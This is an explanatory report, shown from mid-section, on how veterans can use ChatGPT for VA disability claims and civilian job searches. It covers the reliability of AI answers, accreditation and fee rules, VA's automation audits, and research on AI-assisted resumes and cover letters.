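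A disability claim can also fail for several reasons at once. VA might find that the medical records show no current condition and that nothing links the claimed condition to service, and the veteran would have to fix both problems. The comparison is imperfect because a program can check an asset limit exactly, while a VA employee has to weigh a doctor's opinion.

Arunkumar also found a better way to check an explanation. He had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rate its own explanations and those of other models. It was only a little better than chance at telling useful explanations from useless ones when he asked whether the reasons were correct, but it rated the useful one higher in about 97% of comparisons when he asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A veteran might therefore get more from asking "If I fix only this, could VA still deny the claim?" than from asking "Is this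 right?"

### When the user has to supply the facts

In most of these tests, researchers wrote the questions and knew which facts mattered. Veterans often don't know which facts matter, and in medicine this can make a large difference. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recounts an Oxford-led trial in which Bean and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

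The models in that trial are now out of date, but later research has also found problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendations were much more likely to change when the scenario included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

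Veterans who feel undeserving, as Debus described, may play down their conditions. If the second finding carries over to benefits, ChatGPT could then give them too little reason to file.

Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Accredited representatives, whom VA approves to help with disability claims, can question a veteran too. ChatGPT can do some of this if the veteran asks it to request any missing information before answering.

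### Being right once and being right every time

A veteran working through a claim will ask ChatGPT many questions, so consistency matters as well as average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came top with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

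None of this measures knowledge of benefits, and the researchers chose questions that had already caused at least one model to fail. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so pasting the text of a VA letter is probably safer than uploading a photo of it. Even if each answer has a 97% chance of being right, someone who asks ten questions has only a 74% chance of getting ten correct answers, assuming the errors are independent.

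Asking the same question again in a new chat can expose an occasional error, but not one the model makes every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found such repeated errors with rules that have several layers of exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law for certifying spacecraft. The researchers reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. In each of the seven, the model had rejected a case that met the rules, and a veteran who is wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply.

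Detailed instructions made the overall result worse, cutting the wrong rejections from seven to four but leading to 20 wrong approvals. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and his co-authors work for a company that sells a rules engine as an alternative, but they have published their test cases for others to check. Their results mean a veteran cannot rely on two matching answers, or on an answer that was correct last month, and should ask VA or an accredited representative to confirm anything that affects a deadline or a payment.

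## Preparing a disability claim: who may help, and how VA processes it

Anyone may explain VA's rules to a veteran, but only people VA has approved may help prepare a veteran's disability claim. In VA's *Accreditation Frequently Asked Questions*, VA's general counsel, its chief lawyer, distinguishes the two by whether the veteran has expressed an interest in filing a claim and whether the help has any significance beyond getting VA benefits. Preparing a claim generally includes advising someone who is thinking of filing, gathering evidence for them and filling out VA forms.

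Explaining what a supplemental claim is counts as giving information, but reading a veteran's denial letter and advising her to file a supplemental claim with a note from her old clinic counts as helping to prepare the claim.

### Who may help and what they may charge

The main federal rules are 38 U.S.C. 5901, which bars anyone from acting as an agent or attorney on a VA claim without VA's recognition, and 38 U.S.C. 5904, which governs the recognition and fees of agents and attorneys. VA calls this recognition accreditation. The Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Law* (2026) describes three kinds of accredited representative: officers of recognised veterans' organisations, claims agents and attorneys. All must show good character and meet minimum training requirements. Claims agents, who need not be lawyers, must also pass a VA exam.

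| Who helps | Help with preparing a claim | Fee for a first claim | Fee after VA's first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited officer of a veterans' organisation | Allowed | None | None |
| Accredited claims agent or attorney | Allowed | None | A reasonable fee |
| Unaccredited person or company | Not allowed | None | None |

A reasonable fee can be a fixed amount, an hourly rate, a share of the back pay or a combination of these, and VA may review it. Congress has limited these fees since the 1860s, when it capped them at ten dollars to protect veterans from unscrupulous lawyers. The cap lasted until 1988.

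These rules are hard to enforce. In 2006 Congress repealed the criminal penalties for charging a forbidden fee. VA can still take away a representative's accreditation, but that doesn't affect companies that were never accredited. In 2024 VA sent 35 unaccredited representatives letters ordering them to stop. It also refers cases to the Federal Trade Commission and the states, which can act against fraud and unfair business practices.

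States have taken opposite approaches. California, Maine and New Jersey ban fees that federal law does not permit. Louisiana allowed companies to charge up to a limit, but a federal court blocked that law in February 2026 because it conflicted with the federal rules. The state has appealed. Kansas legislators passed a similar bill in March, but the governor vetoed it.

### The dispute over claims companies

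Many unaccredited companies charge veterans for help with first claims anyway. Their defenders argue that the process can overwhelm people and that veterans should be free to pay for private help. Veterans' organisations call the companies "claim sharks". They object that the companies take part of a disabled veteran's compensation for help that accredited officers provide free, and that VA does not supervise the companies.

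According to VFW's *Court Orders Claim Shark Veterans Guardian to Pay Veterans Triple Damages* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina ruled on 10 November 2026 that Veterans Guardian, one of the largest of these companies, must pay the veterans in a class action three times what it had unlawfully collected from them. The company took in $347 million from those veterans, so the total may exceed $1 billion. The court had already found that Veterans Guardian acted as an unaccredited claims agent and broke the state's law on unfair trade practices. Companies like it can therefore face large civil judgments even though there is no federal criminal penalty.

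Veterans Guardian argued that the benefits its customers received should reduce or cancel what it owed. The court disagreed because the unlawful fees were a financial injury in themselves. The ruling does not show whether customers won more than they would have with free help. VFW has a stake in that question because its own officers provide free help.

Shannon, Arnold and Lawrence (2026) reported in *States threaten action against company earning millions off disabled vets* that state attorneys general were investigating another company, Trajector, which had recently filed for bankruptcy while facing civil lawsuits and falling revenue.

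The companies have done better with a free-speech argument. Veterans Guardian sued to block New Jersey's ban, and a federal appeals court held that its advice on which disabilities to list, what evidence to include and how to fill out forms is probably speech. The judges also seriously doubted that a state may forbid fees until VA has made its first decision. They returned the case to the lower court without a final ruling and took no position on the federal ban. But the federal ban also forbids fees before VA's first decision, so a final win for the company would invite a challenge to it. The Supreme Court once upheld the ten-dollar cap, but that case was about veterans' right to hire a lawyer and left the helpers' own right to speak largely unexamined.

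Sellers of AI tools have joined the argument. *2 veterans battle in court and online over defamation, for-profit claims processing* (Jowers, 2026) describes a defamation suit by Andrew Tangen, who runs a county veterans' office in Illinois, against VetClaims.ai and its founder, Lukas Simianer. Tangen alleges they accused him online of backing "fraudsters" to protect a monopoly on helping veterans.

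### The rival bills in Congress

The GUARD VA Benefits Act would restore criminal penalties for unauthorised fees and leave the other rules unchanged. The PLUS for Veterans Act would also restore the penalties, but it would let accredited agents and attorneys charge for first claims. Companies could then enter the system by getting accreditation. The fee could not exceed $12,500 or five times the monthly increase in benefits, whichever was lower. For a claim that raised a veteran's payments by $2,000 a month, the limit would be $10,000.

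Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service still listed both as proposals in July. A larger package now before Congress, the Take Care of America's Veterans Act, does not seem to include either. The House passed it by voice vote on 11 November and sent it to the Senate, according to *Vets groups slam House for quietly passing divisive benefits bill* (Nieberg, 2026). The package's July text has no section title about accreditation or claim fees (Congressional Record, 2026), and the American Legion's list of the package's provisions covers neither subject.

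### Does the law cover a chatbot?

When a veteran describes an injury and asks ChatGPT to write a statement for VA, the result looks much like the work of an accredited representative. One software company has already argued that it needs no accreditation for this kind of service. In Pay Vets Now's *Accreditation and what we are*, the company describes itself as software that veterans use to prepare their own claims, and stresses that the veteran is always the one who files. OpenAI could argue the same, and could add that it charges no fee for claims. The argument has four parts, and they differ in strength:

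1. The veteran files the claim personally. This is true of ChatGPT, but it isn't enough. VA's general counsel considered a lawyer who advises a client on a planned pension claim and leaves the filing to the client, and concluded that the lawyer needs accreditation.
2. No fee depends on the result. ChatGPT Plus costs the same whether VA grants the claim or denies it. That matters for the rules on fees, but accreditation is a separate requirement, and even a lawyer who works for free must have it.
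3. The chatbot only provides general information. This fails once ChatGPT drafts a statement, because the text is about one veteran's case. The general counsel treats advice on a specific application as preparation, and a statement about how one person hurt his back has little use outside VA.
4. No person gives the help. Section 5901 applies to an "individual", and nobody at OpenAI reads the veteran's facts or decides what to write. Veterans Guardian could not use this defence, because its business was advising clients.

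A person who drafted a statement as ChatGPT does would therefore need accreditation. Whether OpenAI needs it depends mostly on the fourth part, which no court appears to have decided. The general counsel does not appear to have published a view on chatbots either.

Software built only for VA claims is in a weaker legal position than ChatGPT because it has no other use. It fits the general counsel's description of claim preparation more closely, and its subscription looks more like a fee for help with a claim. In either case, the law restricts the helper, and veterans may prepare their own claims with any tools they like.

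### OpenAI's own rule on legal advice

OpenAI revised its usage policies at the end of October 2025. The policies forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched the veterans' offer, promising to explain benefits, forms and paperwork.

The two are compatible if ChatGPT only explains. Telling a veteran what a form means is not tailored legal advice, but reading a veteran's denial letter and suggesting which legal argument to make probably is, and under the policy a lawyer should then be involved. Drafting a personal statement falls in between, because most of it is the veteran's own account but choosing which facts to stress takes some knowledge of what VA must find. It is also unclear whether VA accreditation counts as a licence, since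 many accredited representatives are not lawyers.

The policy limits what users may do, but ChatGPT won't necessarily refuse a request that breaks it. OpenAI's "100 chats for veterans" avoid the problem by leaving out disability claims, but veterans using the free year can still ask ChatGPT to draft one.

### Chip's 100% rating

The War Horse reported on Chip, an 80-year-old who served with the Marines in Vietnam and asked the outlet to use only his nickname. In 2025 he told ChatGPT his symptoms of post-traumatic stress and of a cancer related to Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and asked it to write a narrative for a supplemental claim. He proofread the result several times and submitted it. About six weeks later, VA gave him a 100% rating, which raised his monthly payment by $2,000.

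ChatGPT saved Chip some writing, and the draft did not prevent a good result. But we can't tell from his case whether ChatGPT caused the rating, because nobody knows what VA would have decided if he had written the narrative himself. His diagnosis may explain the outcome. For certain cancers, VA assumes that Agent Orange exposure was the cause, so veterans don't have to prove the link. VA also generally rates an active cancer at 100%. If Chip's was active, his medical records could have been enough to get that rating.

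The speed of the decision is weak evidence too. VA was already deciding claims faster in 2025, and some claims took much less time than average. Chip, a former software developer who checked the draft repeatedly, is also an unusual user. Reporters are less likely to hear about denials caused by a statement written with ChatGPT, because the veteran may never know whether the statement was at fault.

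### Who answers for a false statement

The veteran signs the claim and certifies that it is true. Knowingly and wilfully making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, regardless of who or what drafted it. A veteran who honestly overlooks an invented detail has not committed that crime, but VA may doubt the rest of the statement if one date contradicts the medical record. VA can also seek repayment of money it should not have paid.

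A veteran might tell ChatGPT that his knee "hurts a lot on stairs" and get a draft that says "I have been unable to climb stairs since 2014". The draft is more persuasive, but he never said that he couldn't climb stairs or mentioned 2014. He should delete both details unless they are true. Checking the draft for errors like these is more important than checking its style, because the false details may be what makes it convincing.

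Under OpenAI's terms of use, users are responsible for checking what ChatGPT writes. An accredited representative, by contrast, must follow VA's standards of conduct and can lose the right to practise. Veterans can look up a representative on VA's website and complain about a bad one, as VA's *Accreditation, Discipline, & Fees Program* explains.

VA has also begun to look for fraud more systematically. *VA's review of disability claims for fraud won't include past filings* (Kime, 2026) reported in March that the department would use Microsoft software to find suspicious patterns in disability benefits questionnaires. These forms record a medical examiner's findings, so the screening does not target veterans' own statements. A veteran who lets ChatGPT suggest answers for a doctor to copy onto the form would be taking a much greater risk than one who uses it to help write a personal statement.

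### How VA's software summarises the evidence

VA uses automation too. Its main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records for important evidence, then compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the rating. The tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. The tool covers more than 170 of VA's codes for medical conditions, according to Paul Shute, a former VA official who directed benefits automation.

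Shute told The War Horse that collecting the evidence, making sense of it and providing the decision took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. Choosing a rating is one of the quickest steps. Automating the search for evidence can therefore save a lot of time, even though a person still decides. But a busy employee may rely on an automated summary and never open a record it left out.

That happened with an early version, which VA used for veterans who wanted a higher rating for high blood pressure. In September 2023, VA's inspector general (VA OIG), an independent watchdog inside the department, reviewed whether the tool supported accurate decisions. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* reports that the tool missed relevant information, failed to recognise duplicates and picked out false evidence. The reviewers checked two batches of 30 summary sheets and found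 problems in 37% of the first and 57% of the second. Employees reached wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the 60 claims.

Those figures come from a small sample for one condition, and VA told The War Horse that it had since made several improvements to the tool. The inspector general accepted VA's progress in December 2025. People who work with the tool still report problems. Jason Anderson, who decided ratings at VA until May 2025, called it "really hit or miss". It let him handle more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed. Derek Debus, the attorney, has his staff check by hand that VA has considered all of a client's evidence.

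Two other projects would give software a larger role. Since August 2025, VA has been testing a program that fills out disability benefits questionnaires from medical records, which could spare some veterans an examination. VA has indefinitely paused the other project, Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would have proposed a rating for an employee to approve.

### What VA's accuracy figures measure

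In spring 2026, VA decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly by its own three-month measure, below its target of 98%. The share of whole claims with no errors was lower, at 84%, because one claim can cover several conditions. For example, if each decision has a 94% chance of being right and errors are independent, a claim with three conditions has an 83% chance of having no errors.

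VA also has a specialist review three to five randomly chosen claims from each employee every month. Debus compared this to police officers investigating themselves, and would rather judge quality by how many appeals succeed or are sent back for another review. That measure is also flawed, because it leaves out veterans who never appeal.

The accuracy figures can't show whether automation helps or harms, because they combine many kinds of claims and other things changed at the same time. Accuracy was close to 97% in spring 2022. It fell while VA was hiring about 10,000 new employees, who needed training, and according to VA it reached 90% at the end of the Biden administration. The spring 2026 level was the highest in two years. Employees quoted in NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* blamed burnout and mistakes on pressure to process claims whatever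 the consequences.

*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), published in November 2026 by journalists at the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, is more critical. VA employees told Hogan that an automated tool for speeding up reviews makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to denials. Employees see errors that never appear in a quality report, so their accounts are good evidence that the problem continues, but weaker evidence of how common it is across the country.

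Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress in April that no AI in VA's systems "makes a denial", MeriTalk reported. But an employee could still deny a claim because the software missed a document. It makes sense for a veteran writing a statement, with or without ChatGPT, to name the clinic and date of each important record, so that the employee can look for any that the summary leaves out.

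### Did automation ruin 98% of survivors' claims?

VA lets software approve some claims without human involvement. These come from the families of veterans who died of a service-connected condition, and they go through a separate system that reads documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets the rules, the system grants the benefit and writes the letter; otherwise, an employee takes over.

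VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 automated approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. The inspector general's staff examined a sample of 160 and estimated how many of the total had each problem:

| Problem | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Decision or letter did not list the evidence as the law requires | At least 8,000 |
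| Decision lacked the detailed explanation that VA's manual then required | At least 7,900 |
| Letter left out findings in the family's favour | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary listed information in the wrong order | About 6,500 |
| VA made an improper payment | At least 190 |

The word "ruined" is wrong in the headline of the radio station WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). Nearly all the approvals in the review had a deficiency, but every family had received the benefit, and the evidence supported most of the approvals. At least 2% of the approvals led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. The review also left out claims that employees decided, so the 98% figure does not apply to survivors' claims in general.

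Some confusion comes from VA OIG's own wording. Its online summary describes the 2% as decisions with "legal errors", which suggests that the other 98% were lawful. The full review calls the 2% "monetary impact errors" and finds that nearly all the decisions or letters broke legal requirements, mostly those about what VA must tell the family.

One improper payment shows how a fixed rule can fail. Nieberg (2026) reported in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* that the system took two days to approve $22,692 for the family of a veteran who had died of heart disease. It had treated hypertension and pulmonary hypertension as connected, but they are different conditions, and VA needed a doctor's opinion to link them. A rule like this produces the same error in every similar case until someone corrects it.

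The inspector general found no wrongful denials, as expected in a review of approvals. The deficient letters can still hurt families later. A finding in the family's favour, such as that service caused the death, generally binds VA in future reviews of the claim, but a family that never learns of the finding may not know to rely on it. Similar errors turned up in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025. VA told Nieberg that it would carry out the inspector general's recommendations before the end of 2026.

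## Turning military experience into a civilian job application

A VA employee knows what the abbreviations in a veteran's service record mean, but a civilian recruiter usually doesn't. Skills translation means restating a military role, its duties and its scale in terms a civilian employer recognises, without changing the facts. Embellishment adds to the facts, for example with a duty the person never had or a result nobody measured. To tell the two apart, a veteran can consider whether a former supervisor would agree with the new wording.

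OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Career Readiness* (2026), a guide to a workshop for veterans, likewise tells them never to use ChatGPT to invent "experience, credentials, duties, or results".

### A logistics sergeant applies to run a warehouse

Suppose an Army staff sergeant wants a job as a warehouse manager. She has worked in a supply support activity (SSA), a warehouse that stores and issues stock for other Army units. One line of her evaluation reads: "Supervised 8 Soldiers in SSA; managed 2,100 lines of CL IX valued at $3.4M in GCSS-Army; 98% inventory accuracy during NTC rotation."

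CL IX means repair parts, and a line is one type of item. GCSS-Army is the Army's logistics software. It runs on SAP, a business system that many companies use. NTC is the National Training Center in California, where units train in large exercises.

| In the evaluation | Civilian wording | What a chatbot might invent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised 8 Soldiers in SSA | Supervised a team of eight in a warehouse | That she hired the team or ran the whole warehouse |
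| 2,100 lines of CL IX | 2,100 types of repair part | The number of orders filled each day |
| Valued at $3.4M | Stock worth $3.4 million | A budget of $3.4 million |
| GCSS-Army | Inventory software built on SAP | An SAP certification |
| 98% inventory accuracy | 98% inventory accuracy | An improvement from some lower figure |
| NTC rotation | A large field exercise | A combat deployment |

An embellished version might read, "Ran a warehouse with a $3.4 million budget and raised inventory accuracy from 85% to 98%." She led only one team, the $3.4 million was the value of the stock rather than a budget, and nobody recorded the 85%. The line sounds closer to the manager's job, but she would be unable to answer an interviewer who asked how she divided the budget.

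ChatGPT probably makes this kind of mistake because managers' resumes often mention budgets and percentage improvements, and language models tend to follow common patterns. One of OpenAI's "100 chats for veterans" may add to the risk by requesting a bank of resume lines, each "quantified if appropriate". ChatGPT could then make up a number when the veteran has none. The workshop guide has a safer prompt, which tells ChatGPT to ask one question at a time, invent nothing and flag whatever the veteran needs to verify. The veteran's answers can also add facts that the evaluation omits, such as how many orders the team filled each day.

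An accurate translation may also show what experience the sergeant lacks. Nothing in her evaluation suggests that she has recruited staff or controlled spending, and a warehouse manager may have to do both. She is better off learning about these gaps before the interview than letting ChatGPT hide them.

Jacey Eckhart, a career coach who writes for Military.com, tried an older version of ChatGPT and judged that it could get a resume "at least half finished". Current models write much better, but veterans still have to supply the details of their service.

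### Matching a job code to a civilian occupation

The Labor Department's free website My Next Move for Veterans matches military job codes to civilian occupations. A soldier who enters 92A, the Army's code for supply specialists, gets a list of related occupations with typical duties and pay. Every soldier with that code gets the same list, regardless of how many people they supervised. The website doesn't write resumes, so it avoids the risk that ChatGPT will invent a certification. It makes sense to use the website first to find suitable occupations, then ChatGPT to describe the veteran's own record in the language of one of them.

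Keyword search works less well. Fortune (2020) described a combat engineer who would have had to go through more than 22,000 engineering roles in the Washington, D.C., area alone after searching TAP's job database. Combat engineers build bridges and clear minefields, while many civilian engineering jobs require an engineering degree, so the shared word is misleading. ChatGPT can distinguish the two meanings and ask which kind of work the person wants.

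SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, noted in *Google Powers Newest Military Skills Translation Tool* that numerous tools for translating military skills already existed when Google added one to its job search. Even so, RAND found in 2024 that few federal programmes aimed to help veterans translate their skills.

AI Ready Veteran, the Florida nonprofit whose tools run on ChatGPT, goes further than My Next Move. Its translator turns a military specialty into civilian skills and suggests roles at specific employers. OpenAI's *A coach for the hardest career change* (2026) reports more than 1,000 users but not how many found work. The nonprofit's founder, Stephen Hudson, is careful about what the tools can do, saying "I can't get the job for them".

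### The Army's advice to start with a DD-214

The Army gives similar advice to its soldiers, about 100,000 of whom leave each year. In June 2026, Thomas Easterly, who directs a planning office at Carlisle Barracks in Pennsylvania, appeared on the podcast of the Army's transition programme. According to Military Times' *Job search ‘coaches’ gear up to help transitioning troops meet AI challenge* (2026), he recommended giving an AI tool the information in a DD-214, except the Social Security number and other identifiers. Soldiers could then ask which jobs might suit them, what those jobs pay and how likely they are to get hired.

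A DD-214 contains enough information for ChatGPT to suggest a reasonable list of occupations. With web search, ChatGPT can also find pay figures and link to them. But the document doesn't show how many people will apply for a job or what the employer wants, so any percentage ChatGPT gives for the chance of getting hired is a guess.

The discharge document, the DD-214, also provides little material for a resume. The sergeant's team of eight and her 98% accuracy appear in her evaluation but not in her DD-214. In its workshop guide, OpenAI warns veterans not to enter private service records, but one of its 100 chats includes a request for evaluation reports and training records. A veteran can satisfy both by typing the relevant facts instead of uploading the documents, which also avoids some of the privacy risk of sharing a DD-214.

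### Interviews, job offers and training

OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT for practising interviews, comparing job offers and choosing training. Its November 2026 post quotes three veterans, all of whom the company chose, and Newsroom America summarised their accounts:

- Tilak Bhatnagar, who served in the Air Force, used his free year to prepare for a dozen interviews, explain his experience to civilian employers and weigh competing offers. He took a job at a technology company.
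- Sadarian Bell, also from the Air Force, turned nearly ten years in military health care into a civilian resume and practised interview answers aloud in voice mode. He called ChatGPT "my career coach".
- Kelli Ramirez, a Navy veteran, used it to organise her ideas and work through Amazon's self-publishing process. She has since published two books.

Only Bhatnagar's account ends with a job offer. He had a dozen interviews and several offers, so he was already attractive to employers and might have done well without ChatGPT. Bell began planning more than a year before he left, but OpenAI's offer opens only 12 months before, so if he used ChatGPT from the start, he began with the basic version or paid for Plus. Ramirez reached her goal, although almost anyone can use Amazon's service and her books don't show whether writing earns her an income.

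Using voice mode let Bell repeat an answer as often as he liked, and speaking it aloud can reveal that it is too long or full of military terms. Several of the 100 chats set up this kind of practice. In one, ChatGPT plays a hiring manager and judges each answer by whether it describes a situation, a task, the action taken and the result. This can improve the structure of an answer, but ChatGPT doesn't know how a particular interviewer will react.

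In another chat, ChatGPT compares two job offers by salary, benefits, commute, room for growth and culture. It can calculate the first three fairly reliably if the veteran supplies the details, but it can judge a company's culture only from what people have published or what the veteran noticed. People leaving the military also need to compare the offers with what they earn now. Military housing and food allowances are tax-free, so a civilian salary equal to a servicemember's total pay leaves less after tax. ChatGPT can account for this if the user lists each part of their military pay separately.

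None of the three veterans describes using ChatGPT to choose training, but the 100 chats include some that compare the cost, length and job prospects of a four-year degree with those of short certifications, and of cybersecurity boot camps with those of bachelor's programmes. Schools often publish their own job placement rates and may count graduates in ways that inflate them, so a table from ChatGPT can make unreliable figures look comparable. Choosing the wrong programme uses up months of GI Bill benefits.

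Human coaches can question such plans. Lesly Marmolejos, who helps veterans find jobs at Wounded Warrior Project, told Military Times that an AI certification "would be irrelevant in a month". Her colleague Jacob Mousseau, a former Army sergeant, uses AI to turn a career assessment into a plan with realistic jobs, salary ranges, target employers and 30 days of exploration before the person commits. He then teaches veterans to do a simpler version themselves. These veterans get a coach's judgement as well as the software, as did the people Vikki Lampton mentored.

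### Experiments on resumes and cover letters

No published experiment appears to have tested whether ChatGPT helps veterans get jobs, but economists have studied writing help for other jobseekers. Better writing might make an applicant's ability easier to see. It might also act as a signal, where employers treat the effort and skill behind a good application as evidence of ability. If software does the writing, the signal loses its value, and employers who still rely on it will hire worse workers.

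van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, tested these explanations on an online labour market in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. A randomly chosen half of 480,948 new jobseekers got a program that marked errors in spelling, grammar and style and suggested corrections. About 195,000 people went on to submit a resume and win the platform's approval.

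Job seekers who had the program were hired at a rate 8% higher, in relative terms, than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%. They sent no more applications than the others. The program improved the weakest resumes most, because people who already wrote well had little to correct.

Employers gave the workers they hired from the two groups almost identical average ratings, 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten. This supports the view that clearer writing helps employers see real ability. But only about 14% of the jobseekers were in the United States, and the program could correct sentences but not write a whole application. The experiment also could not show whether the people it helped took jobs from others.

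Cover letters changed more when software could write them from scratch. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with written proposals. Before language models were common, a clearly more tailored proposal (by one standard deviation) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully. After workers began using language models widely, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

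Galdin and Silbert then used data from before this change to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to charge more, and without a convincing letter they could not show they were worth it. These figures come from a model of an extreme case, so they do not measure ChatGPT's actual effect on hiring.

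*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform's introduction of its own AI letter writer in April 2023, using data on about five million cover letters. Only some membership plans included the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access made letters more tailored, especially for people who had tailored theirs least before. It also seemed to raise the chance of a reply from the employer by about 5%, but that result did not hold in every check.

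Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers gave more weight to a worker's reputation on the platform. Cui and her co-authors warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers.

Cui and her co-authors found no change in total hiring or wages. This is more compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation than it seems, because the total can stay the same while different people get the jobs. The simulated fall in hiring was only 1.5%, which would be hard to detect. Galdin and Silbert also modelled a market where letters had lost all their value, whereas Cui and her co-authors observed the first few months of a real decline.

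Most workers sent the AI's letter with little or no editing. The same person was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the draft. A substantial increase in editing time went with a rise in the offer rate equal to about two thirds of the average for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them well, so this doesn't prove that the editing caused the offers. The finding still fits the sergeant's case, since only she can add the facts that set her letter apart.

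### When software reads the application

Alvin Carr, a Navy human resources officer who was about to leave the service in July 2026, told Military Times that employers were also widely adopting AI to recruit and screen applicants. In MOAA's *Can AI Help Bridge the Military-to-Civilian Gap?*, Stephen Hudson said his resume "went into a black hole" because one such system could not translate his military experience. His explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since he could not see how the software had scored him.

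Screening software may first convert a resume into a standard form. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares several language models with a commercial hiring model, a program removes personal details and extracts a list of skills. If such a program does not recognise "CL IX" as repair parts, it may leave the sergeant's most relevant experience off the list.

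*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that changing how a resume presents the same competence can change the result of AI screening. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues address how to measure whether such screening is valid. Neither title mentions veterans, and there appears to be no published test of how AI screening treats military experience.

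Researchers could easily design such a test. They could write up real service records in both military and civilian terms, without changing any facts, and submit both versions to several screening systems for the same jobs, alongside resumes from civilians with comparable experience. The difference in ranking between the two versions would show how much the wording affects the software's results. If the version in civilian terms still ranked below the comparable civilians' resumes, something besides wording would also be lowering the veterans' rankings.

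In one of the 100 chats, ChatGPT picks out the main keywords in a job description and suggests where to put them in a resume. The sergeant would be translating her experience if she replaced "CL IX" with "repair parts inventory", but embellishing it if she added "lean management" from the advertisement without having used it.

### If every applicant has the same help

The average job in the Freelancer.com data drew about 51 bids. An applicant who improves her letter may overtake some of the other 50, but if all 51 improve theirs equally, the employer still hires one person and nobody's chances change. Ordinary employers are also receiving more applications. Cui and her co-authors cite a 45% rise in job applications on LinkedIn in 2025, which many people attribute largely to AI.

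The best reply is that veterans have a problem most other applicants don't. Recruiters understand a civilian warehouse supervisor's job title but not the sergeant's, so an equally good tool could help her more. If an employer rejected her only because her resume was hard to understand, translating it would correct a mistake and benefit the employer too. The 2021 experiment offers some support for this, because the weakest resumes improved most and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired.

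Employers' shift from cover letters to work history could help or hurt her. Her years of relevant work become more valuable if employers pay less attention to polished letters. But the employers on Freelancer.com relied on a reputation score they could read at a glance, while a recruiter may not understand her history until she translates it into civilian terms. She also needs recruiters to believe her, and her DD-214 can confirm her specialty and training but not the size of her team or her inventory accuracy.

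Veterans also gain this advantage only over civilian applicants. If several former supply sergeants apply for the same warehouse job and all use ChatGPT, it doesn't help any of them against the others. Translating military experience into civilian terms is likely to help veterans more than general polish does, but no study has measured the difference.

A recommendation from someone the employer trusts is harder to generate. Marmolejos still sends veterans to job fairs and believes referrals matter, and Mousseau called networking "critical this year more than ever". Their advice fits the research, because employers who trust letters less have more reason to rely on people they know. ChatGPT can draft a message to a veteran at a target company, as it does in one of the 100 chats, but recipients may soon discount those messages too.

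### Finding work in 2026

In the launch remarks that FedScoop reported, OpenAI said nearly 70% of veterans call finding employment their biggest challenge, but it didn't name a survey for the figure. It is therefore unclear when the survey took place, which veterans it covered, or whether they chose from a list. Even if accurate, the figure would show how veterans rank their problems, not how many struggle to find work, since someone who found a job within a month could still call it the hardest part of leaving the military.

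Most veterans who want a job have one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-5. Employment status of the civilian population 18 years and over* lists an unemployment rate for October 2026 of 2.7% for all veterans and 3.4% for post-9/11 veterans, compared with 3.8% for people who never served. Among post-9/11 veterans, the rate was 5.4% for women and 3.0% for men.

A single month can be misleading, so the table below adds figures from *Unemployment rate for post-9/11 vets up as job market slumps* (Sisk, 2026) and from Syracuse University's Institute for Veterans and Military Families (IVMF), including its *Employment Situation of Veterans* (2026) and its report for November 2025.

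| Month | Unemployment among post-9/11 veterans |
|---|---|
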